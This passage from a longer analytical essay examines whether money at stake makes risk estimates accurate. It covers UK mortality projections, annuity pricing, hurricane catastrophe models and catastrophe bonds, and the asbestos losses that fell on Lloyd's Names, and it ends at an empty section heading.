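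CMI had to decide whether the pandemic deaths of 2020 and 2021 were useful for predicting future mortality. Treating them like any other deaths would have made projected lives much shorter, but ignoring them might have missed lasting damage to people's health. The 2020 to 2023 versions of the model gave 2020 and 2021 no weight. *CMI Model shows small drop in cohort life expectancy* (2024), a notice from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), reports that the 2023 version gave 2022 and 2023 a weight of 15%. That version put life expectancy at 65 about 21 months below the first version, issued in 2009. Since 2024 the model has given every year full weight and treated the pandemic as a temporary spike in mortality that gradually declines, according to IFoA's *CMI consults on significant changes to mortality projections model* (2025).

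The latest version, CMI_2025, came out in March 2026. IFoA's *CMI Model shows further rise in cohort life expectancy* (2026) reports that this version adds about eight weeks to life expectancy at 65 for men and six for women, because the death rate in 2025 was the lowest on record. These changes are small compared with the errors in the table above, but a projection that changes by only a few weeks a year can still be wrong by years.

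Reinsurers have criticized the model's results. Writing for the reinsurer RGA, Anderson (2024) examined the 2023 version in *Revisiting UK Mortality Projections*. It projected that death rates would worsen for decades among men then aged 50 to 70. Anderson traced this to the early 1990s, when many of these men were between 20 and 40 and an unusually large number of the poorest died from drug overdoses and self-harm. The model treats such a pattern as a feature of the generation and can carry it forward for up to forty years. Anderson argued that these deaths may have little bearing on cancer or heart disease at 80, so the projection might understate what pension schemes will have to pay.

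However, the IFoA notes that in 2025 the death rate for men aged 45–64 was still above its 2015–2019 average, while rates at pension ages reached record lows. Some of Anderson's men were in the 45–64 group, so their disadvantage has lasted into middle age, though it may still fade later. CMI also changed its method in 2024 to allow for different trends at different ages, so the criticism may not apply to the current version. RGA has a financial interest as a reinsurer. Reinsurers that take on longevity risk lose money if they underestimate how long people will live, which gives them good reason to look for this kind of mistake, but they can also charge more if pension schemes expect their members to live longer.

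Models of the same type can also give different projections. RGA's *Clearing the fog* compared the firm's calibration of the CMI model with a Canadian model of the same type. The Canadian model gave higher life expectancies, and almost every choice its designers made contributed to the difference.

### Life insurers and annuity providers

A life insurer loses money if its customers die earlier than it expected, and an annuity provider loses if they die later, so the same wrong projection costs one money and benefits the other. Before 2010, official British projections mostly underestimated lifespans. A life insurer that relied on them would have charged more than it needed to, and an annuity provider would have charged too little.

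Life insurers and annuity providers both have reason to be cautious, but in opposite directions. Suppose a life insurer and an annuity provider both expect 1,000 deaths this year among 100,000 people aged 65. The life insurer might set its premiums as if 1,100 will die, and the annuity provider might set its prices as if only 900 will. Someone who took these prices as beliefs would infer death rates of 1.1% and 0.9%, when both firms expect 1%. If their margins are the same size, the average of the two rates is the rate they both expect.

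Some evidence suggests that annuity and pension assumptions lean towards long lives. CMI's users commonly assume that death rates will improve by 1.5% a year, compared with 1.1% in the ONS projections based on 2022 data. Over thirty years, a constant improvement of 1.5% would leave death rates about 11% lower than an improvement of 1.1%. But the users may be right about their own customers. Pension scheme members and insurance customers tend to come from less deprived areas, and CMI reports that death rates at ages 65–89 in those areas fell about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than in the most deprived areas between 2001 and 2020.

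Milliman's *UK bulk annuity insurers 2023 results* (2024) reports that firms that take over the pensions of whole company schemes made significant gains from changing their longevity assumptions, even though most of them had passed much of the risk to reinsurers. An insurer makes such a gain when it decides that its pensioners will die sooner than it had assumed, because it can then reduce its reserve. This would happen if the earlier assumptions had been deliberately cautious, but also if the firms had honestly expected life expectancy to keep rising as it had in the 2000s and were surprised along with everyone else.

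The same accounts also show a reason to shorten assumed lifespans. A firm that does this reports a profit at once, and if it is wrong, the extra pension payments come decades later. The firm will bear that loss, which favours caution, but its managers care what shareholders believe, which favours optimism. An outsider who sees only the assumption can't tell which had more influence on it.

Life insurers and annuity providers also have different customers, so a high death rate in a life insurer's prices and a low one in an annuity provider's could both be accurate. Most buyers of term cover, which pays out if the customer dies within a fixed number of years, are of working age, while most annuity buyers are in their sixties or older. CMI calculates that in 2025 the death rate was 2% above its 2015–2019 average at ages 20–59, but 7% below it at ages 60–79. IFoA's *Refining mortality trend modelling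 for term assurances* explains how life insurers can adjust the CMI model to allow for the pandemic's later peak among younger people.

The difference also weakens a natural protection for firms that sell both products. If death rates rise at every age, such a firm pays more life claims but fewer pensions. If it had expected the 2015–2019 rates to continue, it would have lost on both products in 2025, because more people of working age and fewer pensioners died than those rates implied. Annuity providers had in fact allowed for a fall in death rates. The IFoA notes that the overall death rate in 2024 was the lowest on record but still above the CMI model's pre-pandemic projection.

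### Data, training, supervision or money

Anyone with good records of ages and deaths can calculate current death rates accurately. Government statisticians, who have no money at stake, do it well enough for CMI to build its model on their figures. A financial stake probably helps in a more limited way, by leading companies to pay for data that governments have no reason to collect. Subscriptions from insurers and other commercial users fund tables for pension scheme members, who live longer than the general population. A pension scheme that used the national table would underestimate how long its members will live.

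Exposure to losses is a weaker explanation for the accuracy of longevity projections, because the losses build up slowly. Suppose an annuity provider has 100,000 pensioners, of whom 3,000 die each year, and it assumes death rates will fall by 1% a year when they actually fall by 2%. In the fifth year there would be about 140 fewer deaths than it expected. Chance would rarely produce a shortfall of more than about 105, so the firm should begin to notice, but a mild winter could have the same effect. The firm can then charge new customers more, but it can't change the income it has promised to existing ones. The full cost may not be clear until after the actuary who chose the rate has retired.

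Professional training could make actuaries accurate whoever employs them, but it may also make their estimates alike. Waldron cites a 1998 survey in which 29 actuaries and four demographers estimated how fast American death rates would fall at ages 65 and over after 2020. The actuaries' median estimate was 0.6% a year, and their answers varied much less than the demographers', though four people are too few to say much about demographers. If actuaries share training, data and an industry model, they can easily make the same error. There is some variety in their methods, as Hymans Robertson's *Longevity benchmarking insights* reports that a number of firms adjust mortality improvements outside the CMI model.

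Regulators require insurers to hold capital in case their estimates are wrong, which helps ensure that insurers can pay and gives them a reason to be cautious. But supervision cannot establish how long people will live, and a supervisor who checks an insurer's assumptions against the industry standard will not find an error in the standard.

Government actuaries are a useful comparison because they have the same training and similar data but do not lose money when they are wrong. In Britain, official statisticians and the industry's shared CMI model both had to lower their life expectancy projections after mortality improvements slowed, so having money at stake did not obviously make the industry model better at predicting the slowdown. The comparison is imperfect because insurers use the CMI model only as a starting point, then choose their own long-term rates and adjustments. A fair test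 would compare the death rates that individual insurers assumed when they sold annuities twenty or thirty years ago with the deaths that followed.

Government actuaries may not be wholly disinterested either. Three members of the president's Cabinet are Social Security Trustees, and projecting longer lives makes the system's finances look worse. The Trustees projected in 2003 that an immediate rise of 1.92 percentage points in the payroll tax would cover the shortfall for 75 years. An independent panel, on which Wilmoth served, thought the assumed improvements in mortality were implausibly small, as an earlier panel had in 1999. Its own mortality assumptions would have added 0.24 points to the shortfall. A wish for better-looking finances could have kept the Trustees' projections of longevity low. But the same panel also thought their immigration figures were too low, and correcting those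 would have reduced the shortfall by 0.25 points. The Lee-Carter forecasts were usually too low as well, though by less, even though they come from a formula and not from officials with an interest in the budget.

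## Reinsurers' prices for hurricanes and other rare catastrophes

An annuity provider that misjudges how fast death rates are falling should begin to notice within about five years. A reinsurer that misjudges hurricanes may notice nothing for a whole career. Suppose it covers a loss that it believes will happen once in 200 years, when the true frequency is once in 50. The chance of thirty years without a claim is:

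if the reinsurer is right: 0.995³⁰ = 86%

if the true frequency is 1 in 50: 0.98³⁰ = 55%

At either frequency, thirty years would more likely than not pass without a catastrophe. Someone who began by thinking the two frequencies equally probable would, after thirty such years, be only 61% sure of the lower one.

The mistake is still expensive. On $100 million of cover, the expected loss is $500,000 a year if the reinsurer's estimate is right and $2 million if it is wrong. A reinsurer that is wrong and charges $1 million, twice the loss it expects, loses $1 million a year on average. But it has a better-than-even chance of collecting $30 million over thirty years and paying no claims. It would have to sell the cover for about 150 years before the chance of at least one claim reached 95%.

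Competition can make this worse. A rival that correctly put the frequency at 1 in 50 would need to charge more than $2 million a year, so it would sell nothing while the underpriced cover was available. The firm with the lowest estimate of the risk soon loses money if claims are frequent, but if they are rare it may win the business without an early loss to correct it.

A reinsurer learns faster if it covers many separate risks. With 100 independent contracts of this kind, it would expect one claim every two years if its estimate were right and two claims a year if it were wrong, and five years would usually be enough to tell which. But one hurricane affects every contract on the same stretch of coast, so a reinsurer learns little more about the frequency of storms from a hundred policies in Miami than from one.

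### Simulated storms in place of experience

Reinsurers therefore rely on simulation. A catastrophe model begins with a catalogue of simulated years, each with its own storms, whose number, tracks and strength are based on the historical weather record. For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every insured building, uses the building's construction to estimate the damage, and applies the policy's terms to find what the insurer would pay. The average over all the years is the expected loss, which the industry calls the average annual loss. The modeller finds rare losses by looking at the worst years. In a catalogue of 100,000 years, the length cited in Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), the 500th-worst year gives the 1-in-200 loss.

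A catastrophe model can use evidence that is missing from insurers' claims records. A hurricane that crossed an empty coast in 1920 cost insurers nothing, but it helps show how often such storms arrive. However, a long simulation does not add observations, and its estimates of rare losses depend heavily on assumptions about the extremes.

In *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, Froot and O'Connell (1999) built a simple model of their own and showed how much the estimated chance of a very large loss can depend on the curve fitted to past losses. They fitted two standard curves to the insured losses from the same 26 hurricanes in the south-eastern United States. The lognormal curve put the chance that such a hurricane would cost more than $15 billion at 0.7%, and the Pareto curve put it at 9.7%. They used the lognormal, which fitted the hurricanes better, and thought the Pareto figure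 "somewhat high". They then simulated 1,250 years, but simulating more years would not have brought the two estimates closer, because a simulation draws its losses from the chosen curve.

### Hurricane Andrew

Catastrophe models existed before most insurers wanted them. Karen Clark founded the first catastrophe modelling company, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), in 1987. AIR had about 30 clients when Hurricane Andrew, a Category 5 storm, reached Florida on 24 August 1992, according to *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (Johnson, 2017).

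Other insurers used cruder methods. An Aon broker recalls in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that reinsurers looked at the total insured value in each state and knew little about where the properties were. According to Insurance Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, insurers used their premiums to estimate how large hurricane losses could be. That method is circular, because an insurer that charges too little for a risk will also underestimate it.

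The industry looked to Hurricane Hugo, which had cost insurers about $4 billion in 1989, as a guide to the worst case. According to Insurance & Technology, people had somehow come to think of $7 billion as the maximum. Soon after Hurricane Andrew struck, AIR told its clients that the insured loss could reach $13 billion. One of its executives recalled in Business Insurance (2012) that reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage". The final insured loss was $15.5 billion.

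Eleven insurers became insolvent. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), this left nearly 25,000 of the 790,000 claims unpaid, worth $500 million. An official who compiles the industry's loss figures recalls in PropertyCasualty360 (2012) that one executive had thought his agents were doing a fine job because so much premium was coming in. His company then paid out more than it had made in the previous 20 years. An insurer can easily go that long without a large loss even when it has badly underpriced the risk.

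Clark argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, an Actuarial Review article first published in November 1992, that the damage should not have surprised insurers. She had a commercial interest because she sold catastrophe models, but the size of insurers' losses supported her argument. Reinsurers soon adopted the models, followed by primary insurers, rating agencies and regulators.

AIR made its $13 billion estimate after Andrew had landed, so the estimate tested the part of the model that turns wind into damage, but not its estimate of how often such a storm arrives. The figure was 16% too low. Modellers disagree even about damage. *When Andrew Returns* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that if Andrew took the same track today, two of the largest modelling firms, RMS and Verisk (which now owns AIR), put the insured loss at about $100 billion, while Clark's present company puts it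 at $70 billion. A track 50 miles further north, through Miami, would cost insurers more than $200 billion.

As catastrophe models spread, reinsurers came to rely on outside firms for risk estimates. Like actuaries, these firms are only indirectly exposed to losses from a wrong estimate. Reinsurers also became more likely to make the same error, because many of them buy their estimates from the same few firms.

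### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds let outsiders compare a model's estimate, the market's price and the eventual loss. An insurer that wants cover sells a bond to investors, whose money goes into safe collateral, so the condition of ability to pay is met from the start. The investors receive interest at the Treasury rate plus a risk premium. The bond typically matures within about three years, and if a specified disaster happens before then, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. According to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), $65.6 billion of these bonds were outstanding at the end of June 2026.

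Most catastrophe bonds pay according to the insurer's own claims, while others use the whole industry's losses or a physical measure such as wind speed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago describes a bond, Mariah Re, whose investors would start to lose money when insured tornado losses passed $825 million. After 983 tornadoes in April and May 2011, AIR's running estimate of those losses reached $836.6 million by the end of October, so investors lost at least $11.6 million.

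The insurer usually hires a modelling firm to calculate a catastrophe bond's expected loss, and the insurer gains if investors think the risk is low. Investors have some protection, because rival modellers often recalculate the figure. Investors also charge much more than the expected loss. *Good News, Bad News and Old News* (Lane, 2026) gives an average expected loss of 2.45% a year for the bonds outstanding in March 2026, and an average yield, excluding interest on the collateral, of 5.98%, about 2.4 times as much.

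This multiple averaged 7.5 among bonds issued in 2001 and 1.86 among those issued in 2017, according to Moody's *Insurance-linked securities*. It also varies between bonds in the same year because, as Bodoff and Gan (2021) point out, it is large when the expected loss is small. Suppose investors want two percentage points plus 1.5 times the expected loss. They would charge 9.5% for a bond with an expected loss of 5%, a multiple of 1.9, and 2.75% for a bond with an expected loss of 0.5%, a multiple of 5.5. Dividing the second price by the market's average multiple of 2.4 would give an expected loss of about 1.1%, more than double the true figure. Prices are therefore a poorer guide to probability for the rarest catastrophes, where other evidence is also scarcest.

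High premiums might mean that investors distrust the models. Tomunen (2021) notes that if the models understated losses, part of what looks like profit would be a correction for the error. The loss record so far points the other way. Lane and Beckwith (2023), in *ILS Losses 2022*, compared the losses that the models implied for 2001–2022 with the actual ones:

| | Modelled | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
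| Losses to investors | $7.67 billion | $5.31 billion |
| Bond deals with a loss, 2001–2022 | 71 | 73 |
| Bond deals with a loss, last ten years | 52 | 68 |

The expected and actual numbers of deals with losses match closely overall because the models' figures were far too high at first and too low later. Subtracting the last ten years from the totals leaves 19 expected and 5 actual deals with losses in 2001–2012. Either chance or a real change in the risk could explain the shift.

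The losses are also uneven. They exceeded the modelled figure in only five of the 22 years, and in 12 years there were none. The "actual" losses for 2022 were estimates based on bond prices after Hurricane Ian. Those prices implied that investors in the affected bonds would lose about a third of their money, whereas investors in bonds hit by earlier disasters had lost 81% on average. Lane and Beckwith expected the Ian losses to grow, but the market's cumulative losses fell during 2023. Artemis' *Cat bond performance ahead of expectations, as losses continue to lag* reports the updated comparison as $4.96 billion of actual losses over 23 years against about $7.7 billion modelled. An extra year should have raised the modelled total by more than this, so the two analyses probably calculated it differently. Lane's firm, Lane Financial, acknowledged that its method, the market or the models might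 be wrong, or that investors might have been lucky.

A later study by the investment manager Neuberger Berman extends the record to 2025. According to Artemis' *Industry index cat bonds outperformed market post-hurricanes Ian and Irma*, losses since 2002 were below modelled losses both for bonds tied to industry losses and for bonds tied to the insurer's own claims. Industry-loss bonds covering the best-understood regions had actual losses of 0.1%, compared with about 2.9% modelled. Bonds with physical triggers had the highest losses, because of losses in less familiar regions.

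Twenty-five years of data cannot settle whether the models overestimate risk. Suppose the models predict that a disaster will hit many bonds once every five years on average, or five times in 25 years. If that rate is exactly right, the chance of three or fewer such disasters is about 27%. If the true rate is 50% higher, the chance is about 6%. A record with losses a third below expectations is therefore fair evidence that the models do not grossly underestimate risk, but weak evidence that they overestimate it.

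The record is even less informative than this, because disasters differ in size and the market was small for most of the period. More than two-fifths of the cover that Lane and Beckwith counted was in force in the last five years. A single storm could also have raised actual losses above the modelled total. If a $200 billion hurricane had hit Miami during those 23 years, and bondholders had borne the same 2% share that Lane and Beckwith calculated for Ian, bondholders would have lost another $4 billion.

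### The five-year hurricane forecasts

The North Atlantic alternates between warm and cool phases that last for decades, and more hurricanes seem to form in the warm ones. After Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma in 2005, the three main modelling firms, AIR, RMS and EQECAT, tried to predict such changes in risk. In 2006 they introduced models of expected losses over the next five years alongside those based on the long-term average. AIR first estimated losses at 40% above that average, then cut the increase to 16% in 2007, according to Insurance Journal (2008).

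Clark had left AIR by then and founded the consultancy Karen Clark & Company, which compared the forecasts with the outcome. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) gives the figures, and Artemis adds the baseline of $10 billion a year that the company used:

| | Insured US hurricane losses, 2006–2010 |
| --- | --- |
| Long-term average | $50.0 billion |
| AIR forecast | $60.4 billion |
| RMS forecast | $67.2 billion |
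| EQECAT forecast | $68.2 billion |
| Actual | $15.2 billion |

Pielke (2011) quotes the company's conclusion that the models had not "demonstrated any skill in projecting near term hurricane losses". RMS replied in PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that its models estimate the average annual number of landfalls and do not predict how many will happen in a particular five-year period.

RMS had a point, though it and Clark both had products to sell. The long-term average was wrong by $35 billion too, so most of the gap came from a quiet spell that neither kind of model claimed to foresee. The outcome cannot show whether raising the average by a fifth or a third was a mistake, but the modellers had no way to show they were right either. Lane describes the original warning as, roughly, a rise from two hurricane landfalls a year to two and a half. It would take about 36 years of counting to distinguish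 that difference clearly from chance, and Lane estimates that a warm phase lasts perhaps 30 to 40 years, so the sea might be cooling again before anyone could confirm the forecast.

The forecasts still affected prices. Clark (2009) called them a radical departure that disrupted coastal markets. According to Lane, EQECAT made the change first and its competitors quickly followed, so a reinsurer that consulted several models would have got similar results. If the increase was excessive, insurers and homeowners on the coast paid for it. The modellers have since reduced their adjustment for warm seas. It raised the estimated chance of a loss by almost 25% for bonds issued in 2006, but by only 9.2% for those issued in 2025, even though North Atlantic temperatures set records in 2023.

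### Why prices jump after a disaster

American catastrophe losses in 1992–94 came to $38.6 billion, more than in the previous 43 years combined, after adjustment for inflation. Froot and O'Connell calculate that by 1993 reinsurance cost five to seven times its historical average per dollar of expected loss. Reinsurers might have raised prices because they learned from Hurricane Andrew that the risk was greater than they had thought, or because they had lost so much capital that they could sell less cover.

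Froot and O'Connell tried to separate these explanations with 489 contracts from 1970 to 1994, arranged by Guy Carpenter, the largest broker in the market. Reinsurers should learn nothing about freezes in New England or earthquakes in California from a hurricane in Florida. If learning raises prices after a hurricane, the prices of contracts with little hurricane risk should barely change. If lost capital raises them, every contract should cost more, because the same capital backs them all.

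Froot and O'Connell found that the evidence mostly favoured lost capital as the explanation for higher prices, with only limited signs of learning. A $10 billion catastrophe raised average prices by 19% to 40%, after allowing for each contract's own exposure, and cut the amount of reinsurance that insurers bought by 5% to 16%. A companion study, *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks* (Froot and O'Connell, 2008), found that prices generally exceeded fair value, especially after large events, and that reinsurers' market power did not fully explain this.

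However, reinsurers may have learned about more than hurricanes from Andrew, since it discredited the way they estimated every kind of catastrophe. In this test, a reinsurer that bought a model in 1993 and raised its earthquake prices as a result would look like one short of capital. Reinsurers adopted models at the same time as the largest price rise in the data, so the estimates probably somewhat overstate the effect of lost capital.

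Catastrophe-bond prices have since moved a lot while the estimated risk has hardly changed. The risk premium paid to investors fell from about 11% in early 2023, after Hurricane Ian, to about 5.2% in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026). The average modelled expected loss went from 2.75% in 2022 to 2.45% in March 2026. Reading the premium as a probability would therefore have suggested that the danger had halved. Reinsurance prices also rise with interest rates, because investors then move money to safer assets, according to Insurance Insider's *Market hardening is more than a reaction to headline-grabbing cat losses*. A bond's modelled expected loss is better evidence of what the market believes than its price, which also reflects how much capital is available.

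### Capital for one year in 200

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. For an insurer exposed to hurricanes, that amount comes largely from a catastrophe model's estimates of extreme losses, which are the hardest of its estimates to check against the historical record.

A supervisor could not easily discover that the model was wrong. As with the mispriced contract, an insurer whose capital would run out once in 50 years on average would probably survive for 30. Comparing many insurers would help only if their failures were independent, and Hurricane Andrew alone caused eleven to fail.

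The standard also shows roughly where the owners' loss is capped, so they have little financial reason to ask whether the 1-in-1,000 loss is twice or ten times as large. Clark warned in Insurance Post that a storm like Andrew hitting Miami would cost nearly twice what the industry was prepared for. S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* is less alarming, reporting that reinsurers' modelled 1-in-250-year losses rose by an average of 9% at the January 2026 renewals but their capital grew faster. Both assessments depend on models of events that have almost never been observed.

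### Climate change and withdrawal

Insurers noticed climate change early. The German reinsurer Munich Re mentioned the warming of the atmosphere in a 1973 publication on floods, long before most governments took an interest. But an insurer risks little by issuing a warning, and the warning can help it justify higher premiums. Its prices are better evidence of how it judges the risk, if one can separate the effect of climate from the other factors in the price.

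Keys and Mulder (2024) found that in 2017, American home insurance cost $220 more in an area whose disaster risk was one standard deviation higher. By 2024 the difference was $615. This increase explains 20% of the rise in premiums over the period, while higher building costs explain 35%. Insurers may have charged more for risk without revising their view of the climate, because they also had to pay more for reinsurance, whose price rises when capital is short.

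Insurers can learn more easily from frequent, smaller disasters than from hurricanes. Verisk's figures, published in the Artemis report, show insured losses from severe American thunderstorms rising from about $4 billion a year in 1998–2005 to over $40 billion in 2021–2025. Insurers received 3.5 million claims a year in the later period, enough to correct a bad price quickly. Verisk attributes the growth to more insured property in the path of storms and costlier repairs, while Euromoney's *Catastrophe risk, climate change and the convergence market* reports that the industry generally thinks floods, storms and wildfires are becoming more frequent, at least partly because of climate change. An insurer can price next year's thunderstorms accurately without knowing which explanation is right. Because it can change its premium every year, it also has no money at stake on the climate of 2050.

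In May 2023 State Farm, one of the largest American home insurers, stopped accepting applications for new home policies in California, citing building costs, growing catastrophe exposure and the reinsurance market. At the time, California barred insurers from using catastrophe models to set wildfire premiums and from charging customers for the cost of reinsurance. An insurer might therefore have stopped selling new policies there even if it could estimate the risk well, because the state did not let it charge accordingly.

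Investors will still take such risks at a price they choose. Artemis reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Mercury Insurance obtained $150 million of cover from a bond for California wildfires and the fires that follow earthquakes. State Farm obtained $1.5 billion for several American perils. State-created insurers in Florida, Texas and Louisiana, which cover many homes private firms avoid, together obtained another $1.5 billion.

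## Losses that arrive decades later: asbestos at Lloyd's of London

A reinsurer may wait thirty years for a hurricane, but it learns most of the cost within months of the storm. A liability insurer, which pays the damages a business owes to people it has harmed, can wait decades after the harm to learn the cost. A worker who breathes asbestos dust, for example, may feel well for twenty years and then develop cancer. Insurers call a liability long-tail when its claims arrive years or decades after they sold the policy.

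The asbestos losses at Lloyd's of London are the hardest case for the argument that judges become accurate when they pay for their errors. Lloyd's is a market in which groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. Until 1994 the investors were private individuals, known as Names, who left the choice and pricing of risks to their syndicate's underwriter. They shared the profits, and if the syndicate ran out of money, each Name was liable without limit for a share of the claims. In a 1987 letter quoted in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002), the writer complained that Lloyd's raised its capital from "housewives with bank guarantees on the family home". Although the Names had so much to lose, their syndicates charged far too little for asbestos.

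### How old claims reached new investors

In the 1950s and 1960s, Lloyd's syndicates sold general liability cover to American manufacturers and reinsured American insurers that sold it. This business had been profitable before the asbestos claims. A policy covered harm that occurred while it was in force, however late the claim came. *Lloyds of London The Curious Case of Equitas Re*, a lawyer's polemic written after 2004, calls such policies "blank checks" and notes that many were still valid. By 1981, syndicates were receiving claims that went back to 1947.

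American courts then made the policies cost insurers more. In 1973 a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers strictly liable, so a sick worker did not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. The courts also had to decide which year's insurer should pay. If a man breathed the dust in 1950 and fell ill in 1975, the 1950 policy covered the claim under the "exposure" theory, and the 1975 policy covered it under the "manifestation" theory. In 1981 one appeals court chose exposure, a lower court chose manifestation, and another appeals court adopted a "triple trigger", which was more favourable to claimants than either.

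The choice of theory greatly affected how much insurers in London would pay. Edward Nelson, who had chaired a group of underwriters that collected information on asbestos, told auditors in January 1982 that the 15,000 claims so far would cost about $2 billion. Insurers in London, including Lloyd's, would pay 40% of this (about $800 million) under the exposure theory and 10% (about $200 million) under the manifestation theory.

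Lloyd's accounting moved the cost from one group of investors, known as Names, to another. Each syndicate was legally a one-year venture that kept its accounts open for three years so that claims could come in. The underwriter then estimated what remained to be paid, and the old year's Names paid that sum to the next year's Names, who took over the claims. This transaction is called reinsurance to close.

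Suppose a syndicate collected £100,000 for liability policies in 1955 and had paid £60,000 in claims by the end of 1957. The underwriter expects another £10,000 of claims. The 1955 Names pay the 1956 Names £10,000 to take over the remaining liability and, ignoring expenses, share a profit of £30,000. A year later the 1956 Names pass the same £10,000 and the same liability to the 1957 Names, and so on. In the 1980s, £2 million of asbestos claims arrive. If nobody has raised the reserve, the Names of that time have £10,000 and its accumulated interest to put towards the claims, and must pay the rest themselves.

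| Step | Who set the price | Who paid if it was too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syndicate sells the policy | Its underwriter at the time | That year's Names, for claims within three years |
| Syndicate closes the year | Its current underwriter, with an auditor's approval | The next year's Names |
| Syndicate reinsures its old years with another syndicate | The other syndicate's underwriter | The other syndicate's Names |

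The same underwriter usually set the closing price on behalf of both the Names who paid it and the Names who received it. Wilkinson and Hertz (1998) point out in *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* that the original Names stayed legally liable to the policyholders. But a policyholder would need to pursue them only if the later Names did not pay, and by then many of the original Names might be dead or bankrupt.

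New Names got little warning from the accounts, partly because syndicates earned interest on premiums for years before paying claims. General liability business at Lloyd's lost £35.8 million on underwriting for the 1979 year but earned £66.4 million on investments, so it still made a profit. The 1980 year came close to breaking even. For the 1983 year, the underwriting loss was £384 million. Lloyd's reported each year's result only after a three-year wait, so Names who joined in the early 1980s saw figures from before the worst losses.

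### The warnings of 1979–82

Underwriters had known for some time that the reserves might be too low. In June 1979, American lawyers advising them recommended reserving $75,000 per claim, but wrote that nobody could estimate how many claims there would be. In April 1981, another lawyer told them that between 8 and 11 million Americans had worked with asbestos since the start of the Second World War, and passed on an official's forecast of 67,000 deaths a year for thirty years.

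On 24 February 1982, six firms that audited more than four-fifths of the syndicates' business wrote to Lloyd's about "the impossibility of determining the liability in respect of asbestosis". The warning was serious because an underwriter who could not estimate the remaining claims was supposed to leave the year open, which would have kept the losses with that year's existing Names.

Murray Lawrence, the deputy chairman of Lloyd's, replied with guidance to the market on 18 March. He told syndicates to reserve on whichever legal theory was worse for them, to add a substantial sum for claims not yet reported, and to consider leaving a year open if asbestos made up much of its reserves, but he did not set a minimum. A draft had instructed agents to tell their Names about asbestos, but the governing committee changed the instruction to strong advice. Two days earlier, another committee had decided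 not to mention asbestos specifically in its briefing for interviews with prospective Names.

The auditors accepted the guidance and went on approving accounts. Most forecasts of the number of claims were far too low, both inside and outside Lloyd's:

| Forecast | Number | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nelson, January 1982 | 25,000 claims by the mid to late 1980s | About 100,000 by the end of 1988 |
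| Nelson, March 1982 | 50,000 new claims in ten years | About 100,000 by the end of 1988 |
| Conning, an American investment analyst, September 1982 | 40,000–90,000 successful claimants | About 450,000 claims by 2000 |
| Bankruptcy plan for the manufacturer Johns Manville, 1984 | 44,000 claims against that company | 240,000 by 1995, over 400,000 by 2000 |
| The same plan, revised in 1986 | 83,000–100,000 | As above |

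Three underwriters had meanwhile agreed to take over other syndicates' old liabilities. One of them, Richard Outhwaite, sold Lawrence's syndicate unlimited cover for two-thirds of its old losses above $55 million, and another, Meacock, took the remaining third. As with underpriced hurricane cover, the business went to whoever estimated the losses lowest. Outhwaite's syndicates later accounted for about £84 million of Lloyd's £354 million underwriting loss on general liability for the 1985 year, and their Names had to pay.

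### The bill and the settlement

Lloyd's lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, according to Wilkinson and Hertz. Asbestos was only part of the cause. American pollution claims were also slow to arrive, and syndicates had reinsured one another so heavily against catastrophes that they passed the same losses around the market several times. In 1993 a panel set up at Lloyd's found that latent liabilities such as asbestos and pollution were the most common reason accounts could not close, responsible for 42% of cases. About 26,000 Names had a share in such accounts.

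In 1996 Lloyd's created a reinsurance company, Equitas, to take over everything that syndicates still owed on policies from 1992 and earlier. The Names, Lloyd's and firms in the market paid it a premium of £14.7 billion. To help the Names pay and to end their lawsuits, Lloyd's offered them a settlement worth £3.2 billion. All but 1,752 of more than 33,000 Names accepted. Underwriting agents and their insurers contributed £981 million and auditors £156 million. Some of the cost therefore reached the firms that had made or approved the estimates, but only after years of litigation.

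The Names' liability was unlimited in law, but they could not pay more than they had. Wilkinson and Hertz, whose firm advised policyholders, noted that the Names would be liable again if Equitas ran out of money. Calculating its reserves had taken about three years and cost over £100 million. Asbestos, pollution and health claims made up roughly 40% of the liabilities. At first the estimate looked safe, and by March 1998 Equitas had a surplus of £718 million.

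A few years later, Equitas added £711 million to its reserves because Americans were filing more asbestos claims than it had expected, even though insurers had been studying these claims for two decades. Insurance Journal reports that analysts thought the increase might still not be enough.

Policyholders may have borne some of the cost too. The polemic against Equitas accuses it of persuading companies to accept too little by warning that it might become insolvent. It quotes a 1999 speech in which Equitas's claims director argued that a policyholder could do better by taking $36.84 at once than by litigating for ten years over $100. That calculation allowed for interest, legal costs and the chance of losing, so it does not prove that anyone was cheated. The polemic also said that insolvency appeared imminent, which turned out to be wrong. In 2007 National Indemnity, part of Warren Buffett's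 Berkshire Hathaway, took over the business and agreed to provide up to $7 billion of further cover, and in 2009 an English court released the Names from their old liabilities. By 2020, claims had used up $2.63 billion of the new cover because losses had again exceeded the reserves.

American insurers had the same difficulty. In *The Third Wave of Asbestos Liabilities*, Hartley, Wilt and Sirgo (2015) calculate that the industry had charged $49 billion against its profits for asbestos since 1996. It had paid out $42 billion of this and added $7 billion to reserves, which stood at $19.4 billion. An insurer that has reserved enough for old claims can pay them without any new charge. Since 2009, though, the industry had charged about as much as it paid out, roughly $2 billion a year, which suggests that it was recognizing the cost only as the bills came in.

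Hartley and colleagues estimated that insurers would need another $7 billion to $13 billion for mesothelioma, a cancer that even brief exposure to asbestos can cause, because cases were exceeding the industry's projections by a growing margin. Wilt's firm sells research to insurers and investors, and the estimate depends on its guess that each claim would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million. But forecasts had been too low before. In 1982 Conning put the insurance industry's total asbestos bill at between $4 billion and $10 billion, and thought the lower figure more likely. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference between that forecast and $49 billion.

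### Law, medicine or concealment

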